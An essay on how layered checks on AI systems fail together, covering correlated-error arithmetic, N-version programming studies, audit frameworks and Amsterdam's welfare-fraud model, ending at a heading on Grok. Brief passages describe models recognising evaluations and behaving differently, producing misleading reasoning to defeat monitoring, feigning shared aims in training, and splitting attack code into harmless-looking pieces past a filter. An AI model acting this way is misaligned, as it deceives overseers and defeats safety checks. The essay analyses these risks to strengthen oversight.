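Suppose an AI product has 1,000 faults and goes through three independent checks that each miss 20%. The first check leaves 200 faults, the second leaves 40 and the third leaves 8, so 0.8% get through.

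Now suppose that 50 of the faults appear only when people write in Swahili, and that all three checks use only English. Each check still misses 200 faults in total, so it misses these 50 and 150 of the other 950, or about 15.8% of them. The chance that all three checks miss any given one of those 950 is 0.158³, or about 0.4%, which adds about 4 faults to the 50. About 54 faults, or 5.4%, now get through, nearly seven times as many as before, even though each check misses the same number as it did before.

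| Checks | Faults that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 8 |
| Three checks that use only English | 54 |
| The same three, plus a fourth of the same kind | 51 |
| The same three, plus an unrelated check that misses half of all faults | 27 |

A fourth English-only check catches just three more faults, while a much less accurate check catches 27 more if its misses are independent of those of the other three.

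Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider two extreme cases for ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the failure rate stays at 10%, ten times that of a single method that fails 1% of the time.

Most real checks fall somewhere in between. For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both miss as

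*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, independent checks both miss 0.5% of faults. A correlation of only 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%. The most it can reach is 5%, when the worse check misses everything that the better one misses.

### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. Some engineers had proposed running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer, assuming that the programs would rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities write programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers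 told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on the same million test cases.

Each program gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

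Knight and Leveson reject similar training as the explanation for the shared faults. The students had varied education and experience, and the shared faults the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. If so, two audit firms that never speak to each other could still overlook the same fault in an AI system. Auditors with similar training may miss even more of the same faults, since they are also likely to share habits and assumptions.

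Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to them. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using the same specification, they obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

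Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three by majority vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed 419. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a trio, but not those shared by at least two.

Using different AI models also helps, but only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of five programs gained less than half the reliability they would have gained if they had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs in a group.

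Layered checks have an advantage over voting because a single alarm can be enough to stop a release. None of Knight and Leveson's tests made all 27 programs fail, so comparing all the programs' answers would have exposed every failure. But layering also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of safe products, together they flag about 14%, and a company that keeps investigating false alarms may start to ignore them.

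### What AI checks have in common

Checks on AI can miss the same harms because they start from the same list of threats. According to Bengio and colleagues, most leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Only a minority cover child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination. Suppose a company's framework leaves out sexualised images of real people. If the company bases its red team's instructions on the framework and hires an auditor to check whether it has followed it, neither the red team nor the auditor is likely to look for such images.

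Shared test sets cause a similar problem. A developer might train its model to resist a public collection of attacks, and a red team and a government evaluator might then test the model with the same collection. Using the collection three times would provide little more evidence than using it once.

Checks that rely on the developer's documents inherit any errors in them. Reviewers who read only a company's risk report will repeat its mistakes, and so will a regulator who reads only the reviewers' summary.

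Assessors who depend on the same funder may all have the same reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, so a second auditor hired on the same terms would probably have reported a false reading too. Charitable funding can create a milder form of this problem if one foundation supports most of the independent assessors and they all study the risks it considers important.

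Several checks can also fail together because of how the model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that frontier models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. A benchmark, a red-team exercise and an official evaluation could then all give the same false reassurance. Reports of incidents in real use would not have this weakness.

AI models now do some of the checking, and they tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. AI checkers may therefore share more mistakes just as people come to rely on them more.

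Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the internal activity. That share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, partly because some models were more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also cite research in which a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

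Safeguards, like checks, can share weaknesses. Dung and Mai considered which of seven conditions might cause each of seven AI safety methods to fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI model or from a weaker model. All three were vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including a model that learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning, not experiments, and call them exploratory. If they are right, a company that combines these three methods gets much less protection than three independent methods would give.

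### When one check weakens another

*Hot cheese*, which proposes a revision of Reason's Swiss cheese model, notes that critics find the original too simple and static. Adding a check to an organisation can make its existing checks worse, whereas in a simple picture of cheese slices, a new slice never enlarges the holes in the others. Staff may test a product less carefully once it has a certificate. A law that names three tests may lead a company to spend its whole testing budget on them and give up the open-ended searches that used to find unexpected problems.

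Adding a check can make the existing checkers less careful, which can cancel its benefit. Suppose a company's testers miss 20% of faults, and the company adds an independent audit that misses half of the faults that reach it. Only 10% of faults now get through. If the testers relax because they expect the auditor to catch their mistakes, and begin to miss 40%, then 20% of faults get through, as many as before the audit. If they miss more than 40%, the product is less safe than it was without the audit.

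We lack direct evidence that certificates make AI companies careless, but people have argued that other checks allow less care. Knight and Leveson report that supporters of running several programs together argued that each program could then be less reliable. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Bengio and colleagues note that people who oversee AI systems often trust them too much, which makes human review a weaker backup than it appears.

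One technical safeguard can also undermine another. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But if they train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to produce misleading reasoning, which makes monitoring less useful.

In the example, the testers would have to miss twice as many faults before the audit became worthless, so if they became slightly less careful, most of the audit's benefit would remain. The quality of an added check matters a great deal, partly because it can affect how well other checks work. When Gujarat's auditors began to report honestly, the regulator had better evidence and the factories cut their pollution. The old audits probably weakened the regulator, because they hid most of the plants that were over the limit.

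Good drafting can reduce the risk that a law will narrow testing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, does this by calling for state-of-the-art methods. Lawmakers could also require developers to reserve part of their testing time for open-ended searches. Auditors can discourage complacency by stating on a certificate what they did not examine.

### Making the layers differ

Hardware engineers look for causes that could make several backups fail together, and change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system with triple redundancy. An AI company could similarly list the ways its checks might fail and mark which checks each one would defeat. It could also plant faults in a test model, as researchers do in auditing games, and record which faults every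 check missed. This would reveal some of the weaknesses the checks share, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

One of the easiest ways to make checks differ is to give the people doing them different access. A red team using the public product can find out what a determined customer could make it do, while an auditor with internal records can find out whether anyone approved its release. METR's assessor inside Anthropic, for example, found flaws in the company's monitoring that an outsider would probably have missed.

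Assessors should also have different incentives. A company's own testers know the product well but may want it to launch on time. Bounty hunters earn money by finding faults but have little reason to look for ones that carry no reward. An auditor paid from a compulsory levy gains nothing from a launch or a discovery, so it can give a more believable verdict when the other two find nothing.

The timing of checks matters because some faults arise or become visible only after release. Incident reports can reveal how people really use a product and what happens after the company changes it. Even later, a supplier that screens orders for dangerous genetic sequences may stop someone from building a biological weapon when every check on the AI model has failed.

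Findings from different checks need to reach people with separate authority to act. Suppose a red team, an auditor and a monitoring team all find the same dangerous fault and report it to one executive, who wants to launch the product that week. That executive can overrule all three. If one of the reports also goes to a regulator with the power to delay the release, the executive can no longer decide alone to launch.

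## Frameworks that combine the checks

Researchers, companies and governments have designed several frameworks that combine checks on AI, but they define "layer" differently. A layer can be a part of the system to examine, a kind of test, a department of the company or a degree of confidence. A company that has every layer of one framework could therefore lack most of the layers in another.

To see the differences, suppose a developer announces that its safeguards stop its model from giving meaningful help with cyberattacks. The model refuses many harmful requests, a filter screens users' messages and the model's replies, and staff close the accounts of people who seem to be planning attacks. A start-up has built a coding assistant on the model. Before anyone can rely on the developer's claim, somebody has to define "meaningful help", attack the safeguards, check that they are running in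 every product, and order repairs if they fail.

### Company, model and product

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides auditing work by what the auditors examine. It builds on a design of three connected audits from *Auditing large language models* (2023).

A governance audit covers the company that develops the model. The auditors review how it manages risk, document how it built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible for what. They need more access for this than for the other two audits, including access to staff, premises and internal documents.

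A model audit takes place after the model's initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. The auditors test how well the model performs, whether people can extract its training data, and how it handles unexpected or hostile input. They need access to the model's internals and training data, but not to the company's records of its decisions.

An application audit covers a product built on the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and matches the uses the developer intended. They also examine the product's effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. They usually need only ordinary API access.

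Mökander and colleagues want each group of auditors to use what the others have found.

| From | To | What the auditors pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Model audit | Training datasets and access to the model |
| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses |
| Model audit | Application audit | The model's known limitations |
| Application audit | Model audit | Logs of what the product produced |
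| Application audit | Governance audit | Reports of the product's effects and failures |

For the claim about cyberattacks, governance auditors would check whether the developer has put someone in charge of preventing misuse and forbids customers to use the model for hacking. Model auditors would attack the model and might find that it refuses to write an attack program but will write the same program in ten harmless-looking pieces. The application auditors would then know to check whether the start-up's coding assistant looks for this pattern across a whole conversation. Without that information, they might try only direct requests and conclude that the assistant is safe.

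The audits provide effective assurance only if somebody coordinates them, and Mökander and colleagues do not say who should do this. They suggest that different organisations could carry out the three audits, because few have all the necessary skills. They list five kinds of body that could do the work, from private firms to an international organisation, but do not choose among them.

*Auditing large language models* argues that checking compliance is not enough, because standards for these models had yet to emerge and one model can have many uses. It therefore relies on open-ended searches for risk at the company and model levels. These searches may catch harms that no standard mentions. It uses compliance checks at the product level, where laws on matters such as hiring or medicine already apply.

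The design also calls for outside auditors who work closely with the developer to fix what they find. This gives auditors better information, but it can compromise their judgement, because an auditor who helped redesign the filter would partly be judging their own work at the next audit.

The start-up would get less scrutiny than the developer. Mökander and colleagues would not require governance audits of companies that build on other companies' models, because there are too many, and would audit only some products. If the start-up relaxed its filter to save money, nobody might examine how it made the decision. The developer could respond by supplying its model only to companies whose products have passed an audit. It might lose customers, and it could not enforce the condition if it had published the model's weights.

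### The Carnegie Mellon trials

Mökander and colleagues offered a blueprint, whereas Kim and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, have tried out a framework on working systems. Like the three-layered audit, it covers both the organisation and the technology. It has four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- a set of interview questions for each of those people
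- a rubric for comparing the work and its results with best practice
- a template for a report that recommends improvements

The assessors consider everyone from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and the communities it affects. For the claim about cyberattacks, they might interview the engineer who built the filter and the staff who handle its alerts. If the engineer believes somebody reads every alert, but the staff say they read one in twenty, the assessors have found a fault that attacking the model would not reveal.

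Kim and colleagues applied the framework to a tool that tags documents at a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The framework was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. They also interviewed six experts, whose views supported the approach. The trials showed that assessors need to adapt the procedure to the organisation and that the timing of an assessment matters.

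Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early. They ran both trials themselves, and the experts judged how useful the framework seemed without having used it on a system of their own. Kim and colleagues also did not try to show that organisations with better procedures produce better systems, although the framework depends on that assumption. A trial with planted faults, like the auditing games, would measure how many problems the assessors miss.

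### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests a product rather than an organisation. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three kinds of test. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm that the product can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, testers try to make the product fail. In field testing, people use it as ordinary customers would, so that evaluators can see its good and bad effects.

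NIST tried this in a pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were deliberately harmless. In one, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, and NIST (2025) treated the spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. In another, it had to plan meals that respected the user's diet, and in the third, it had to plan a journey without confidently inventing facts.

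An application could break the spoiler rule by revealing the ending or by withholding information that gives nothing away. A filter against cyberattacks can fail in the same two ways, by allowing a criminal to get help breaking into a network or by blocking a programmer from getting help repairing one.

After the tests, the human testers answered questionnaires and trained annotators read the conversations. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined responses from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers with annotations of 196 sessions to score three of the applications from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk).

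| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each kind of test gave the worst score for a different application. The overall score is the highest, and so worst, of the three, so leaving out the prepared prompts would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 3.39. To explain that gap, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the field testers may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated questions badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask.

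Using the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, which would happen with an average (about 4.2 for the meal planner). But it also lets one unreliable result decide the outcome, and the meal planner's high score came from a small sample. Greenberg and colleagues did not rank the applications because they had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were.

Field testers and annotators sometimes disagreed. The testers gave the television guide a worse score than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58) but gave the meal planner a better one (2.03 against 3.56). In 111 of 741 initial judgements, the annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

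In an ARIA-style test of the coding assistant, evaluators would try a fixed set of requests for attack code, and red-teamers would then adapt their requests to get past the filter. Ordinary programmers would use the assistant for their daily work and could report whether the filter obstructs them, but few would know whether an answer would help a skilled attacker. Nobody would check whether staff close attackers' accounts, because ARIA tests the application, not the company.

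Findings from each layer can still inform the others over time. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said that later evaluations can examine what red-teamers discover, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the ARIA style, which should make it easier for other organisations to run them.

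ARIA cannot make anyone fix a fault, and according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, it is not designed for oversight or certification. NIST is also not required to publish everything it finds. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an ARIA exercise and found 139 new ways to break them. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never released the results, reportedly because of political pressure.

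### Three lines inside the company

Companies in finance, aviation and other industries often divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which they call lines of defence. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applied the idea to AI developers. The managers who run research and build products form the first line and must control the risks they create. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, and they advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They examine the work of both groups and report to the board of directors, which can overrule management.

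Internal auditors belong to the "third line", but they are company employees, not third parties. Schuett treats outside auditors as an addition to them. Outside auditors may lack background knowledge and usually see the company at only one point in time, while internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries.

In the example, the developer's product managers would build and test the filter. Compliance staff would help define what counts as meaningful help and would question the managers' test results. The internal auditors could then hire a red team to find what both groups had missed. Schuett cites a similar exercise at OpenAI, which asked outside experts to look for ways to misuse its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it.

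Dividing the work in this way can expose gaps between departments. For example, product managers might assume that the security team watches for customers who are planning attacks, while the security team believes its job is to protect the company's own network. Nobody is then watching the customers, even though each team may be doing its job well. Internal auditors have a good chance of noticing the gap because they examine how the whole company manages risk.

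In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals who had heard of the arrangement, 75% reported that their organisations followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence was a survey about internal audit alone, at 37 multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited departments perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but their perceptions may improve after an audit even if the risk does not fall.

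Banks' experience with the model is a warning, because they were already using it before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management helped to cause. Regulators responded to the crisis by recommending the model more strongly. Schuett considers past scandals only weak evidence against it, since companies may have applied it badly.

Critics complain that dividing responsibility can weaken it. Schuett quotes their warning that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Compliance staff may also not realise that they see only what product managers choose to show them. Internal auditors will make the same mistake if they rely on the same flattering cyber tests instead of commissioning their own.

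When Schuett wrote, the leading AI research companies did not appear to have adopted the model, and internal auditors at the big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. An AI company could adopt the model without waiting for a law. Its board could then delay a release or dismiss the chief executive, but if the directors want to launch quickly, the internal auditors have nobody else to turn to.

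### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Brundage and colleagues note that the method comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems. A published safety framework describes how a company will manage risk in general, whereas a safety case must justify a conclusion about a particular system. For example, a developer might break its claim about cyberattacks into four steps.

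| Step in the argument | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The company knows which kinds of help would make a serious attack easier | Analysis by security specialists |
| The model or the filter blocks requests for that help | Red-team results |
| The same safeguards run in every product, including the start-up's | An audit of the products' settings |
| Staff stop attackers who get past the safeguards before they do serious damage | Case records and practice drills |

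Setting out the argument shows what each piece of evidence can support. The red team may have tried hard to defeat the filter, but its results do not show whether the start-up has switched the filter on. Reviewers can also accept all four steps and still dispute the conclusion, because someone who steals the model's weights can run the model without any of these safeguards. The argument therefore needs another step about security.

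An attack has to get past every layer of protection, so adding a safeguard helps. This safety case, however, depends on all four of its steps being true. If each step is 90% likely to be true and the steps are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A developer can therefore have good evidence for every step and still have a fairly weak case.

The developer usually writes the safety case, so it can leave out awkward evidence and choose the easiest definition of meaningful help. Brundage and colleagues would have outside auditors verify most or all of the argument in a moderately thorough audit, and all its important parts in a more demanding one. To guard against abstraction errors, they also want researchers to develop a safety case for a whole company that combines evidence about its models, computing hardware and management.

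A safety case has no force unless somebody can reject it. A board could block a model's release until it sees a convincing case, and so could a regulator if the law required its approval. A safety case that the developer writes after deciding to launch is unlikely to have much effect.

### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the state's approach to frontier AI "trust but verify", and SB 53 put much of that approach into law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise. The companies must disclose evidence about those precautions, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Like other supporters of disclosure laws, Singer and colleagues expect this evidence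 to help lawmakers write better rules later.

SB 53 would require the developer in the example to cover catastrophic cyberattacks in its safety framework and report critical incidents. But it wouldn't require anyone outside the company to test the filter by attacking it, so officials might not learn that the filter was weak until criminals had defeated it.

The 2025 report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. It gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes this passage against SB 53. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

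That criticism is convincing for claims like the one about cyberattacks, which nobody can check by reading. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit, although its auditors need only check whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

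The Carnegie study also illustrates how often people who can verify companies' claims take jobs at those companies or in government. Since working on it, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another writer to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

### Markets of licensed verifiers

A government that lacks expertise could license private organisations to do the verifying. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" of this kind. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a related system of independent verification organisations.

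California's SB 813 is a cautious step in this direction. It provides for such organisations but does not oblige developers to use them. Bogen told CIO Dive, a technology news site, that she expected it to be the first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

If the government prohibited AI products from giving criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks, one verifier might have experts attack the developer's filter for 200 hours, while another might run an automated test over a weekend. A developer that could choose between them would have an obvious reason to prefer the weekend test. Competition could reward verifiers for inventing better tests or for offering easier ones, and Mökander and colleagues see both possibilities in private auditing.

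The government could withdraw the licence of a verifier whose clients cause too much harm. This would work best for frequent harms, such as fraud, because officials could soon compare the verifiers' records. It would work badly for rare disasters. If one verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 5% chance, then after five years the safer group has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the more dangerous group still has a 77% chance of one. Officials would need to judge the verifiers' methods instead of waiting for results, and that would require much of the expertise they had hoped to get from the verifiers.

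### Four levels of assurance

Audits under any of these frameworks can reach conclusions that deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. At higher levels, auditors see more information, accept fewer claims without checking them and spend longer on the work.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see or do | What they take on trust |
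|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks, at most a few months | Query several versions of a system, switch filters on and off, read some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | See some of the internals, read test logs and records of decisions, interview staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them |
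| AAL-3, high | Several years | See all the internals of every model, monitor continuously, examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also use tamper-evident records, inspect hardware and make surprise visits | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption methods |

At AAL-1, auditors who tested the filter might find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents. A clean result would be limited because the test is short and based mainly on queries, and the auditors would learn little about the developer's other products.

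Auditors at AAL-2 would repeat a sample of the developer's own cyber tests, check whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model they tested was the one customers were using. But the developer could still have an undisclosed second model with no filter.

AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment of this kind. One method is to check how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have performed 100 units of work in a month but its records account for only 70, auditors would investigate the other 30. The chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have trained an undisclosed model. At this level, auditors could say with confidence that the developer's safeguards cover all its major models. Someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors.

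AAL-4 auditors would assume that a rich and determined company was trying to cheat. They would look for hidden training runs, even fairly small ones, inspect buildings at short notice and take some chips apart to check for tampering. Several teams would work separately so that one compromised team could not mislead everyone. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

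In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors cannot yet account reliably for all of a large company's computing, because they lack a way to prove that its training records are genuine. They also lack dependable tools for detecting undisclosed training and for analysing everything inside a model. For AAL-4, auditors would also have to verify the hardware, since a tampered chip could produce false records. Brundage and colleagues thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were uncertain about both dates.

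They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The cost of AAL-2 should not be a serious obstacle for large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that revenue.

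The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, though they are easy to misread as safety grades. A finding at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible would deserve more confidence than a favourable finding at AAL-1. Reports should therefore give the level and the finding together. Real audits may also fall between levels. When METR's assessor attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026, the three weeks of work would suit AAL-1, but the assessor's knowledge of internal systems went well beyond that level.

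Brundage and colleagues propose using government purchasing and insurance, as well as legislation, to get companies to accept audits. They want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, particularly for defence and health care. They also want governments to settle whether insurance policies cover harm from AI, since an insurer that has to pay for a cyberattack has a reason to check how well an AI system's filter works.

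### The frameworks compared

The table compares the frameworks on scope, evidence and enforcement. Some of them can be used together. For example, a licensed verifier could examine a developer's safety case at AAL-2.

| Framework | Scope | Evidence | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layered audit | The developer, its model and selected products | Linked audit reports and logs from use | The developer can refuse to supply products that fail |
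| Carnegie Mellon framework | One system and the people responsible for it | Interviews, documents and results, scored against best practice | The organisation that invited the assessors |
| ARIA | One application | Prepared tests, attacks and ordinary use | Nobody |
| Three lines | How one company manages its risks | Internal reviews, audits and commissioned red teaming | The board |
| Safety case | Whatever the claim covers | An argument that links tests and audits to a conclusion | Whoever can refuse approval |
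| "Trust but verify" | Catastrophic risks from frontier developers | Company disclosures and incident reports, plus an audit in Illinois | The state attorney general, through the courts |
| Licensed verifiers | Whatever the licence covers | The verifier's own tests and reviews | The verifier or the government, if the law gives them the power |
| AI Assurance Levels | One system at AAL-1, widening to the whole company | Tests and records, with less taken on trust at each level | Customers and insurers, or a regulator that requires audits |

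"Trust but verify" depends on a law, because otherwise a company could stop disclosing whenever the evidence became embarrassing. A market of licensed verifiers also needs a law to make developers take part. The three lines can work without legislation because a board already has authority over its managers. The three-layered audit and the Assurance Levels can be partly enforced through contracts, but only while the developer, its customers or its insurers want the checks. Safety cases and the Carnegie Mellon framework give people better grounds for a decision but give no one the power to enforce it, and NIST chose not to use ARIA for enforcement.

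If the developer in the example refused to let outsiders test its filter, its customers could switch to another provider, but only a law could force it to allow the tests.

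## Three harms followed through the checks

The frameworks describe how checks should work together. Three recent cases show what some checks did in practice: a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. For each case, it helps to ask which check could have revealed the harm beforehand, what that check produced, who had the power to act on it, and how long they took.

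### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more faulty applications among those it did investigate. It developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of information to score each application and sent high-scoring applications to an investigator. The model could not reject anyone, but an investigator could ask for an applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their home.

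Amsterdam consulted on its welfare fraud model and tested it for bias before trying it on real applicants. Other governments had done much less, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which presents the methods of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

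Before it could test for bias, Amsterdam had to decide how to measure it. The original model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

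The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the third measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the second measure because needless investigations harm applicants, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly.

A model that makes mistakes cannot score the same for both groups on all four measures if one group has more faulty applications than the other. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, a perfect result on the city's measure. It would flag 28% of the sound Dutch applications (15 out of 53) and 37% of the sound non-Dutch ones (15 out of 40). An auditor who used a different measure could therefore fail a model that the city had passed.

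In its first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The existing process, in which staff chose whom to investigate, had different biases. It was harder on women than on men, and seemed slightly easier on non-Dutch applicants.

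The developers then reweighted the training data so that faulty applications counted for more if they came from people with Western nationalities and for less if they came from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for sound applications. This removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than a staff member at picking out applications worth investigating. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the journalists' work, the consultant who managed the pilot believed that the early results had vindicated the approach.

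From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also failed at its main purpose, because the city carried out more investigations but was barely more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the model.

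The earlier tests misled the city partly because staff had judged more than half of the training examples worth investigating, whereas in normal work they flagged only about 7% of people. Such a difference can greatly reduce the share of a model's flags that are right. Suppose a model catches 65% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 35% of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, 65% of its flags will be right, but if 7% are faulty, only about 12% will be. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold score for flagging people too low and could easily have corrected this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

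The pilot exposed the problem. Because the city owned the model, it could act on the result without asking a regulator or court, and it did so about three months after the pilot ended. But the people whom the model wrongly flagged that summer had already faced investigation. The city could have learned much of what the pilot showed more safely by running the reweighted model alongside its staff without acting on its flags. That would also have kept a basis for comparison, which the city lost when the model took over from staff completely.

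The journalists' audit also had limits. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

### Grok's images

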